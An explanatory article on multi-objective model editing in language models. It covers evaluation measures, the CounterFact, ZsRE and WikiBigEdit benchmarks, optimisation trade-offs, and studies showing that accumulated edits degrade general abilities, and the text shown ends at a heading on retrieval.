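# Multi-objective model editing: changing chosen facts in a language model while preserving the rest of its behaviour

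## What an edit should change, what it should leave alone, and how both are measured

Model editing changes what a trained language model answers about chosen facts without retraining the model. Many papers call this knowledge editing. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its factual content is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which don't change when the facts do. After a new president is elected, for example, the model still names the previous one. An editing algorithm, called an editor, makes the model give the new name instead. Most editors alter some of the weights, but a few leave them unchanged and add an external memory or extra text in the prompt.

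Making a model give the new name is usually easier than preserving the rest of its behaviour. The model uses the same weights to recall the names of other presidents, do arithmetic and write grammatical sentences, so changing them for one fact can disturb any of these abilities. Multi-objective model editing treats giving the new answer and preserving everything else as separate goals, and looks for a good compromise between them.

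### One edit and the questions around it

A standard example, which appears in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model will not have learned it from training text. If the model then answers "Rome", the edit is very probably the cause. Prompts related to this edit fall into several kinds, each with its own desired result.

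| Prompt | Before the edit | Wanted after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Rome | edit success |
| The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Paris | Rome | generality |
| In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Italy | portability |
| The Louvre is in | Paris | Paris | locality |
| A school arithmetic problem | a correct solution | a correct solution | general capability |

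Two alternatives to editing are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on text containing the new fact, and retrieval, in which a search system finds a relevant document and puts it into the prompt. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons against fine-tuning: even its more efficient variants take a lot of computation, and unconstrained training on a few new facts can make the model overfit to them and lose old ones. The survey's objection to retrieval is that it leaves the model's own stored knowledge out of date. It does, but this matters only if the stored knowledge is what one wants to fix. Someone who just needs correct answers may not care where they come from, and *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues for similar reasons that new facts should be supplied in the prompt and editing abandoned. The case for editing is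 strongest where a lookup for every question is impractical, or where the model should use the new fact without a reminder.

### The measures

The model is $f$ before editing and $f^*$ after. An edit $e$ consists of a prompt $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e^*$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

**Edit success** is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit:

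$$\text{edit success} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*(x_e) = y_e^*\}$$

Papers also call it reliability, efficacy or accuracy. **Generality** applies the same test to a set $N(e)$ of rewordings:

$$\text{generality} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in N(e)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*(x) = y_e^*\}$$

**Locality**, also known as specificity, concerns prompts that the edit should not touch. With $O(e)$ for a set of such prompts, the survey literature usually writes it as

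$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in O(e)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*(x) = f(x)\}$$

though a good deal of practice departs from this formula, as will appear below.

**Portability** asks whether the consequences of the new fact have arrived too. It averages over a set $R(e)$ of questions whose answers follow from the edit, each with its own correct answer $y_x$:

$$\text{portability} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R(e)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*(x) = y_x\}$$

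Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure, portability, in *Editing Large Language Models* because the rewordings then in use changed little beyond the phrasing. They tested three kinds of consequence: the subject under another name, the relation reversed (which tower does Rome have?), and a question one reasoning step away. Portability can be much lower than edit success. ROME, a 2022 editor that rewrites a single weight matrix, put the new answer into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, in over 99 per cent of cases on both standard test sets. On the questions one step away it scored 50.91, and plain fine-tuning of the same part of the model scored 1.34. *Knowledge Updating?* later compared ten editors and found appreciable portability in only one, at about 10 per cent.

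**General capability** covers performance on broad tests that have nothing to do with the edited facts. There is no agreed formula, but in practice researchers average the scores $s_t$ on $T$ tests and compare the result with that of the unedited model:

$$\text{general capability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(f^*)$$

Papers measure general capability with different tests, so a score from one can rarely be compared with a score from another. *SCAN* (2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) averages MMLU with five older language-understanding tasks. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses question answering, sentiment analysis, reasoning and summarisation.

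The way edits are applied also affects every measure. By default, as Yao and colleagues note, an experimenter makes one edit, tests the model and undoes the edit before making the next. In sequential editing, the edits accumulate in the same model. In batch editing, a single computation makes many edits together. Experimenters also combine the two by applying one batch after another. Scores tend to be much worse after a thousand accumulated edits than after one.

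### CounterFact and ZsRE

Nearly all of the field's results come from two collections of facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, CounterFact, to test model edits. Each of its 21,919 records has one false statement to install, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts, which name different subjects for which the old answer is true. One record, reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), changes the workplace of the singer Selma Kurz from Vienna to London. One of its neighbourhood prompts places Leibniz at work in Vienna, a fact the edit should leave unchanged. Each record also has prompts for generating longer text, which Meng and colleagues score for fluency (which drops when the text becomes repetitive) and consistency with reference articles.

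CounterFact has its own way of deciding whether an edit worked. It does not look at what the model would actually write. It compares two probabilities, and counts a success when the new answer has become likelier than the old:

$$P_{f^*}(\text{Rome} \mid x_e) > P_{f^*}(\text{Paris} \mid x_e)$$

This is a lenient test, since some third word could be likelier than both. An unedited model can also pass it on some records. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, gave the false answer the higher probability in 22.2 per cent of records.

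ZsRE was originally built to train systems to extract facts from sentences. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues paid crowd workers to write question templates, such as "Where did x graduate from?", for relations in the Wikidata knowledge base. After checks they kept 1,192 templates for 120 relations, and filling in the names gave over 30 million examples. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) turned the collection into an editing test. Only 30 per cent of it had paraphrases, so the researchers made more by translating questions into German and back, and discarded any rewording to which the unedited model gave a different answer. To test locality, some versions use another ZsRE question chosen at random, while others, including the one in *EvoEdit* (2025), use Natural Questions, a separate question-answering dataset.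 Scoring normally requires the wanted answer to rank first, which is stricter than CounterFact's comparison.

Choosing locality questions at random is a weakness, because an edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower is far more likely to change answers about the Louvre than answers about a film actor. Meng and colleagues found ZsRE's locality score too insensitive to detect damage. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 before any edit and between 23.2 and 24.9 after edits by seven editors, including fine-tuning. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 78.1 to 40.4.

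### Two meanings of locality

For the Louvre prompt, there are two common ways to say that nothing went wrong. **Likelihood-based locality**, the CounterFact version, requires that the true answer stay likelier than the newly installed one:

$$P_{f^*}(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The Louvre is in}) > P_{f^*}(\text{Rome} \mid \text{The Louvre is in})$$

**Unchanged-output locality** requires the model's output to stay the same after the edit, $f^*(x) = f(x)$, whether or not that output was true. Suppose an edit changes the model's top answer for the Louvre from "Paris" to "London", with "Paris" now second and "Rome" far behind. The edit passes the likelihood test, because "Paris" still ranks above "Rome", but fails the unchanged-output test. If instead the unedited model rated "Rome" above "Paris", an editor that changes nothing would fail the likelihood test and pass the unchanged-output test.

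Published results on CounterFact show roughly how large the difference is. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report the likelihood-based scores, and Yao and colleagues report the unchanged-output score for ROME. For the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports the likelihood-based scores, and Park and colleagues report the unchanged-output scores. AlphaEdit is an editor designed to avoid disturbing stored facts.

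| Model | Likelihood-based locality | Unchanged-output locality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83.0 | 100 |
| GPT-J after ROME, one edit at a time | 78.9 | 93.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 89.48 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B after AlphaEdit | 67.88 | 31.0 |

The rows do not come from matched experiments. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits in batches of 100 and kept only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so part of the gap in the last row may come from the set-up. Still, the pattern makes sense. Light edits look worse by likelihood because that score also includes the model's old mistakes, while heavy edits look better because most of the damage produces answers that are neither "Paris" nor "Rome". The distance from the unedited row is more informative than the score itself. AlphaEdit lowers Llama 3's score by about 22 points on one scale and 69 on the other.

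"Unchanged" also needs a definition. On ZsRE, Park and colleagues checked whether the opening tokens of the response stayed the same after editing. For GPT-J edited with AlphaEdit, the first token was unchanged in 94.4 per cent of cases and the first four tokens in 41.6 per cent. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* makes the likelihood test harder in another way, by putting the edited statement before the neighbourhood prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

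Evaluations on ZsRE also commonly check the edited model's answer against the one in the dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested this check on an unedited model, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B. They asked it 2,000 sampled ZsRE locality questions and had a second model judge whether each response agreed with the dataset. About 33 per cent did. Only 0.5 per cent of those matched the dataset's wording exactly, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

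A softer variant feeds the model the dataset's answer piece by piece and counts how often the model ranks the next piece first. It has the opposite fault, because once "Massachusetts" is in place, "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict whatever the question was. The unedited model scored 40.6 on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 on those where it did not. The measure barely separates facts the model has from facts it lacks, so it is poor at detecting lost facts.

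Liu and colleagues propose comparing the whole probability distribution before and after the edit. The usual quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_f \,\|\, P_{f^*}) = \sum_{t} P_f(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_f(t \mid x)}{P_{f^*}(t \mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports it together with top-$k$ overlap, the percentage of the $k$ likeliest tokens that stay on the list. If four of the five likeliest tokens remain, the overlap is 80. These measures need no answer key, and they register a drift that has not yet changed the top answer. They have not displaced the older scores: *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still presents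 success, generality and locality as the three standard metrics.

### Reading the scores together

A useless editor can score perfectly on some measures. One that does nothing has perfect unchanged-output locality, and one that makes the model output "Rome" for every prompt has perfect edit success and generality on an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Real systems come close to both extremes. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on CounterFact edits, edit success reached 100 and generality 96.6, but likelihood-based locality fell to 10.3. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model and got 99.90 for edit success and 1.02 for unchanged-output locality.

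A common remedy is to report the harmonic mean of edit success $S$, generality $G$ and locality $L$:

$$\frac{3}{1/S + 1/G + 1/L}$$

The lowest of the three scores largely determines the mean, so two good scores cannot make up for a bad one. However, the mean does not show which score was bad. Unedited GPT-J gets 23.6 on CounterFact and fine-tuned GPT-J gets 25.5, although the unedited model has not learned the new facts and the fine-tuned model has overwritten the old ones.

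Locality also has to be measured separately from general capability. Park and colleagues found that Llama 3 averaged 63.4 on the six general tests before editing and 62.2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, but its unchanged-output locality on the neighbourhood prompts fell to 31.0. When they edited Qwen2.5 with MEMIT, the general average rose from 28.9 to 34.8 while locality fell to 9.2. The general tests mostly cover abilities that have little to do with the edited facts, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower can corrupt neighbouring facts and barely change the scores.

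### Several goals at once

The invented scores below, for three editors, illustrate most of the terms used in multi-objective optimisation.

| Editor | Edit success | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 85 |
| C | 88 | 80 |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Editor B beats C on both goals, so B dominates C. Nothing dominates A or B, because switching from one to the other improves one goal and worsens the other. Options that nothing dominates are called Pareto optimal, and together they make up the Pareto front. Whether an editor is on the front depends on which goals the table includes. If C left the model with a better MMLU score than B did, adding that column would put C on the front.

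There are two usual ways to choose between A and B. A weighted sum multiplies the score on each goal by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, B wins by 87.5 to 79, and A wins only if edit success carries more than about 76 per cent of the weight. A constraint sets a limit on one goal and optimises the other. If locality must be at least 80, the best choice is B, but if 55 is enough, the best choice is A.

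A constraint can select some editors that no weighted sum can. Suppose an editor D has an edit success of 93 and a locality of 70. No other editor dominates it, but no choice of weights selects it. D scores higher than B only when edit success has over 83 per cent of the weight, and at those weights A scores higher than both. Requiring a locality of at least 65 does select D. Weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal points like this wherever the front bends inwards.

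An editing algorithm works with losses instead of scores. A loss is a number that shrinks as a goal comes closer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make it small. Liu and colleagues write the general aim of editing as a weighted sum. In slightly simplified notation it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{edit}}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i^*\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{u} L_{\text{keep}}\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

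with $n$ facts to change and $u$ prompts to leave alone. The number $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. The $u$ prompts form the preservation set, a sample (often from Wikipedia) that stands in for everything the edit must not disturb, and the targets for them are the unedited model's own outputs.

Wang and colleagues state the problem as a constraint: minimise the editing loss subject to $f^*(x) = f(x)$ for every input outside the scope of the edits. Nobody can check every input, and hardly any change to the weights would pass. A workable version uses the preservation set and allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

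$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

A tolerance is easier to interpret than a weight because it sets how much damage is acceptable. A weight sets only how heavily damage is penalised, and the amount that results depends on the optimisation. Tuning a weight also requires a locality score that responds to it. Liu and colleagues found that the older scores correlate only weakly with the strength of the preservation term, so extra edit success can easily seem to have caused no extra damage.

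During the optimisation itself the two losses may pull the weights in different directions. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and an algorithm takes small steps against it. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the editing loss and $g_k$ that of the preservation loss. The gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos(g_e, g_k) = \frac{g_e \cdot g_k}{\|g_e\|\,\|g_k\|} < 0$$

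A small step against $g_e$ then raises the preservation loss. For example, with only two weights, the gradients $g_e = (1, 0)$ and $g_k = (-0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of $-0.6$. A step of size 0.1 against $g_e$ lowers the editing loss by 0.1 and raises the preservation loss by 0.06. Both losses can still fall despite this conflict, since the step $-0.1(g_e + g_k)$ lowers each by 0.04. The result also depends on the gradients' relative sizes. If $g_k$ is ten times shorter and points the same way, the same formula gives a step that lowers the editing loss by 0.094 but raises the preservation loss by 0.005.

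Editing has a similar imbalance built in. A preservation loss that measures departure from the original model has its minimum at the original weights, so its gradient there is zero. The first step therefore depends only on the loss for the new fact, and the preservation loss starts to affect the updates only once some behaviour has changed.

### Keys and values

The goals collide inside particular matrices. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers that successively refine one vector per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which handles each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix $W$:

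$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that the feed-forward block works as a memory. The first matrix holds keys, which are patterns that the incoming text may match, and the second holds a value for each key. They drew 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, such as fragments about television shows or fragments ending in a time range. But a typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it.

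Meng and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, and most editing research uses their definitions. They treat only the second matrix, $W$, as the store. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ when the model reads the last token of a subject's name, and the value $v = Wk$ is the vector that comes out. To find where facts are stored, they scrambled the subject in 1,000 factual prompts, then restored parts of the model's internal state to see which brought back the right answer. At the last token of the subject, restoring the feed-forward outputs of middle layers helped considerably more than restoring attention.

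On this reading, an edit to the Eiffel Tower means finding a value $v^*$ that makes the model say "Rome" and a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that $(W + \Delta)k = v^*$. Preservation means $\Delta k_j \approx 0$ for the key $k_j$ of every other subject. The smallest change that achieves the edit is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta k_j = \frac{k^{\top}k_j}{k^{\top}k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

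The Louvre's value thus moves in the same direction as the Eiffel Tower's, by an amount proportional to the overlap between their keys. If $k^{\top}k_j$ is 0.3 times $k^{\top}k$, the Louvre's value moves 30 per cent as far. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts for this reason. Subjects that share an attribute with the edited one probably lie close to it in the model's internal space, so a linear change to the weights would affect them most.

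## Tests that showed editing damaging other abilities

In January 2024, two groups independently published tests of how editing affects a model's general abilities. Gu, Xu and colleagues wrote *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, and Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli wrote *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Both groups found that an editing method could add new facts and still leave the model useless for other tasks.

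### Collapse on general tests

Gu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with facts from ZsRE, then tested them on eight tasks, including maths problems, question answering, dialogue summaries and sentiment analysis. They used four editors: ROME; MEMIT, its successor, which spreads each edit over several layers; MEND, in which a second network calculates the weight changes; and KN, which tries to identify the individual neurons behind a fact and adjusts their output. A single KN edit changed less than 1 per cent of Llama 1's weights but reduced its scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated and fell more gradually as edits accumulated. When all the edits were made in one batch, most scores with MEND and MEMIT still fell as the batch grew.

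Later that year, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, applied longer series of CounterFact edits, one fact at a time. The table shows MMLU scores for Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.9 before editing. PMET is a close relative of MEMIT.

| Editor | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not reported |
| MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
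| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score near 0 means the model no longer gives usable answers. One of the paper's examples is a maths problem about a program's downloads, whose answer is 366. Llama 2 still solved it after ten ROME edits, but after 50 it answered 9 in fluent English, and after 100 it printed "4." repeatedly. When Li and colleagues increased the number of edits to 10,000, using ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the models returned empty strings or random characters.

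The two steady rows, for PMET and MEND, are weak evidence that these methods preserve other abilities. PMET reduced another model, Mistral 7B, to a score of 0 after only 20 edits. MEND's scores do not show whether its edits worked, and Gupta and colleagues found that it could not reliably make a series of edits to the same model. MMLU can also miss damage. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost under 4 per cent of its MMLU score but almost a third of its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

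### A slow decline, then a sudden break

Gupta and colleagues tracked how the damage builds up by applying CounterFact edits one by one to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. About every ten edits, they tested the model on four language-understanding tasks and checked whether the earlier edits still held. With ROME, the model at first forgot a few earlier edits and lost a little ability on the tasks. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, made it forget almost everything. After that, it could no longer do the tasks, and further edits stopped working.

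The distance between the edited matrix and the original grew slowly until that edit, then jumped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the other layers, which had been trained to work with the original matrix, could no longer use the edited matrix's output.

To find out whether the last edit or the accumulation of edits had broken the model, researchers applied the last edit alone to an unedited model. With ROME, that edit broke the unedited model too, and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, the model broke later, after roughly 1,400 edits, and editing the same fact first did no harm, so the failure came from accumulation.

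Some of ROME's single-edit failures may have occurred because its original code computed keys inconsistently. A corrected version, R-ROME, also collapsed within a few hundred edits when Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*.

### Testing without the answer key

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the editors' high success rates were also inflated, largely because the usual test gives the model part of the right answer. The studies described above had accepted those rates.

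A language model normally writes one token, reads it back, and uses it to choose the next. In **teacher forcing**, the piece-by-piece scoring mentioned earlier for ZsRE's locality questions, the tester replaces the model's own tokens with the correct ones. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" (counting each name as one token), but the edit has failed and the model would begin with "Albert".

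| Step | What the model reads | Its next token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Albert | no |
| 2 | the question, then "Wilhelm" | Conrad | yes |
| 3 | the question, then "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | yes |

The score is two out of three, although a user would probably have read "Albert Einstein". For an edit prompt $x$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1^*, \dots, y_m^*$, the score is

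$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{t} P_{f^*}(t \mid x,\, y_1^*, \dots, y_{j-1}^*) = y_j^*\Big\}$$

In ordinary generation, the model predicts each token using its own earlier tokens $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1}$ instead of the correct ones, so an early mistake carries over into the rest of the answer.

Teacher forcing also supplies the answer's length, because the test stops after $m$ tokens. When it could generate freely, one edited model answered the Nobel question correctly but then kept repeating the name. Others then added something false.

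Yang and colleagues measured each of these effects on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. The table shows edit success in per cent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate copy of some weights.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, question alone | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Put a task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
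| Let the model read its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a second model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The largest drop for all four editors is in the last row. Part of that drop may have little to do with editing, because this version of Llama 3 has no instruction training, and such models often generate rambling text after a correct answer.

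The questions came from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 that Yang and colleagues assembled from three ordinary question-answering datasets. With one edit at a time, averaged over three models and up to six editors, edit success on QAEdit fell from 95.6 to 38.9 per cent in the realistic test. It also fell on the older test sets, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit don't explain the drop.

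After 1,000 sequential edits, success on QAEdit averaged about 9 per cent. On Llama 3, ROME and MEMIT scored almost zero for both success and locality. FT-M had the highest success, 22.9 per cent, with a locality of 0.4. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added memory, had perfect locality but a success rate of 2.2 per cent. Some newer work has changed its methods accordingly, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which treats ordinary generation as a core measure.

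### Half a million real changes

Even 1,000 CounterFact edits are few compared with the number of facts that change in the world. Thede and colleagues built a larger and more natural test, WikiBigEdit, by comparing snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. The differences gave them 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Before any update, the five models they tested, all with seven or eight billion weights, failed on about 82 per cent of the questions.

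Each fact has a rewording, a second rewording in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and a locality question about a similar subject. Some facts also combine into two-step questions. For example, after one update that the podcast was named after the iPod and another that Apple makes the iPod, the model should be able to name the maker of the product the podcast was named after.

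On Llama 2, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model. LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, did better than any of them. It worked well for about 100,000 updates before it too declined, most of all on locality and two-step questions. Thede and colleagues then tried averaging the newly trained matrices into the old ones after each batch, with a weight of 0.25. This version learned more slowly at first, but it overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and continued to learn new facts until the end of the test.

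Later editing methods have improved on some of these results, though over much shorter runs of edits. *KLOD* (2026) reports a locality of 56.30 after 3,000 WikiBigEdit updates, about 21 points above two fine-tuning methods.

### Newer models

The problem persists in more recent models. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five pairings of a model with an editing method, making 1,000 edits in each and using published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MMLU scores fell to chance in three pairings: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT on Mistral 7B, and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral 7B. Edit success stayed at 100 per cent throughout, and locality looked normal.

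The AlphaEdit result is surprising because *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* found no catastrophic collapse on Llama 3 or GPT-J even after 10,000 edits. The choice of model may explain the difference. Anand also used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that protect existing knowledge, which could have weakened the editor.

Real medical updates caused damage after far fewer edits. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) edited 283 comparisons of cancer treatments, published since 2025, into versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 in weekly batches. A typical update is that one drug combination works worse than another for a certain cancer. MEMIT raised accuracy on the updates by 21 points, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. Both editors also damaged neighbouring medical facts and general capability. On open-ended questions that required reasoning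 with the new facts, scores fell by up to 59 points.

In a smaller retest on WikiBigEdit, MEMIT gained 38.1 points on the updates and lost only 1.9 on locality, so the damage depends a good deal on the kind of fact and the set-up.

Editing may more easily damage models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 100 edits with weight-changing methods reduced the accuracy of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to nearly zero. Even when an edit changed the next token as intended, the model often returned to the old fact while reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that also accept images, notes that standard tests miss such failures because they check only the answer.

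*MMKU-Bench* (2026) compared ways of updating two models that handle images and text, and found that editors such as WISE preserved general capability better than most kinds of fine-tuning. In the MedKIT tests, however, WISE reduced the models' general competence by about 10 per cent.

None of the models in these text-only studies has more than 12 billion weights. Li and colleagues found that larger models in one family lost ability more slowly than smaller ones when edited with ROME, but not when edited with MEMIT, so it is hard to predict how much ability a much larger model would lose.

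### Goals that the objective leaves out

These results support a general argument for editing with several objectives. Many weight changes can install the same fact, and the editor's objective determines which one is made. If the objective doesn't include arithmetic, a change that ruins arithmetic can score as well as one that spares it. A single edit may happen to spare it, but a thousand edits in a row probably won't. Other abilities also need to be measured, because researchers choose layers, step sizes and stopping points by looking at scores and can easily settle on values that harm an ability nobody tested.

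The rambling answers in Yang and colleagues' test fit this argument, because ROME and MEMIT raise the probability of the new answer's tokens but their loss does not reward the model for stopping afterwards.

Anand gives a subtler example, with a cautious version of LoRA whose settings came from edit success and locality alone. After 1,000 edits, Qwen's MMLU score was the same as before, 62.75. Anand then tested how the model chose between its own memory and a document. For each of 174 facts that no edit had touched, the model read a passage $c$ along with the question $q$. The measure was the difference

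$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ a rival one. The further $M$ is from zero, the more confident the choice. Some passages gave a genuine update and others a falsehood, so a good model should be most confident where it is right.

Editing weakened the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The error rate among the model's more confident choices, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after a random weight change of the same size. MMLU scores did not reflect this change or the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.8 to 29.0.

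Results from two recent editing methods suggest that it helps to make preserving other behaviour an explicit goal. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalises changes to a weight according to an estimate of how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Over a series of 1,000 edits, the model's perplexity rose only from 10.8 (after the first 200) to 11.1, while AlphaEdit's scores on programming and science tests fell. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits vectors that the model looks up for short word sequences, and penalises large changes to those that many texts share. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks. But a simpler method that edited the same kind of vectors without the penalty also kept most of the score, so much of the protection may come from the choice to edit these vectors.

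A goal left out of the objective has no protection, but it isn't always sacrificed. PMET has no term for MMLU, yet Llama 2's MMLU score held up after 1,000 PMET edits. But including a preservation goal isn't always enough to prevent damage. ROME and MEMIT are both designed to limit the disturbance to existing keys, and the collapses described above still occurred.

### Would fewer or smaller edits be enough?

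One objection is that people should make fewer edits. Li and colleagues conclude that most current editors are suitable for a few dozen changes at most, which may be enough for someone who wants to correct ten errors. Yang and colleagues found that single edits did little harm to locality.

Even a single edit can damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found single ROME edits that pushed perplexity above 1,000 in each of the three models it examined. A user could test the model after every edit and undo the harmful ones, but would still need a measure of general capability. A few dozen edits also won't keep a general-purpose model current, since the smallest WikiBigEdit batch, covering less than three weeks, has 26,790 questions.

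The other version of the objection is that each edit should change the weights less. Gu and colleagues blamed the damage on excessive changes that overfit the model to the new facts. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10 per cent of the entries in the update exceeded 17.1 per cent of the original weight. After 15 edits, 52.2 per cent did. Their remedy, RECT, computes the relative change of each entry,

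$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

and keeps only the entries with the largest $\delta_{ij}$, setting the rest to zero. Keeping the top 40 per cent preserved over 94 per cent of edit success and generality, and general scores improved on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

RECT has performed poorly in harder tests. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B scored close to zero on three language tasks after RECT made 100 edits with longer, free-form texts. *FisherEdit* also found that RECT reduced performance in programming and science. Other evidence suggests that the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size, and a limit on size alone doesn't separate harmful directions from harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues capped the size of the weight changes in fine-tuning, and the model still quickly forgot its earlier edits. In Anand's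 experiment, random noise as large as the LoRA update lowered MMLU by only a quarter of a point and barely affected the model's judgement of documents.

### Would retrieval make editing unnecessary?

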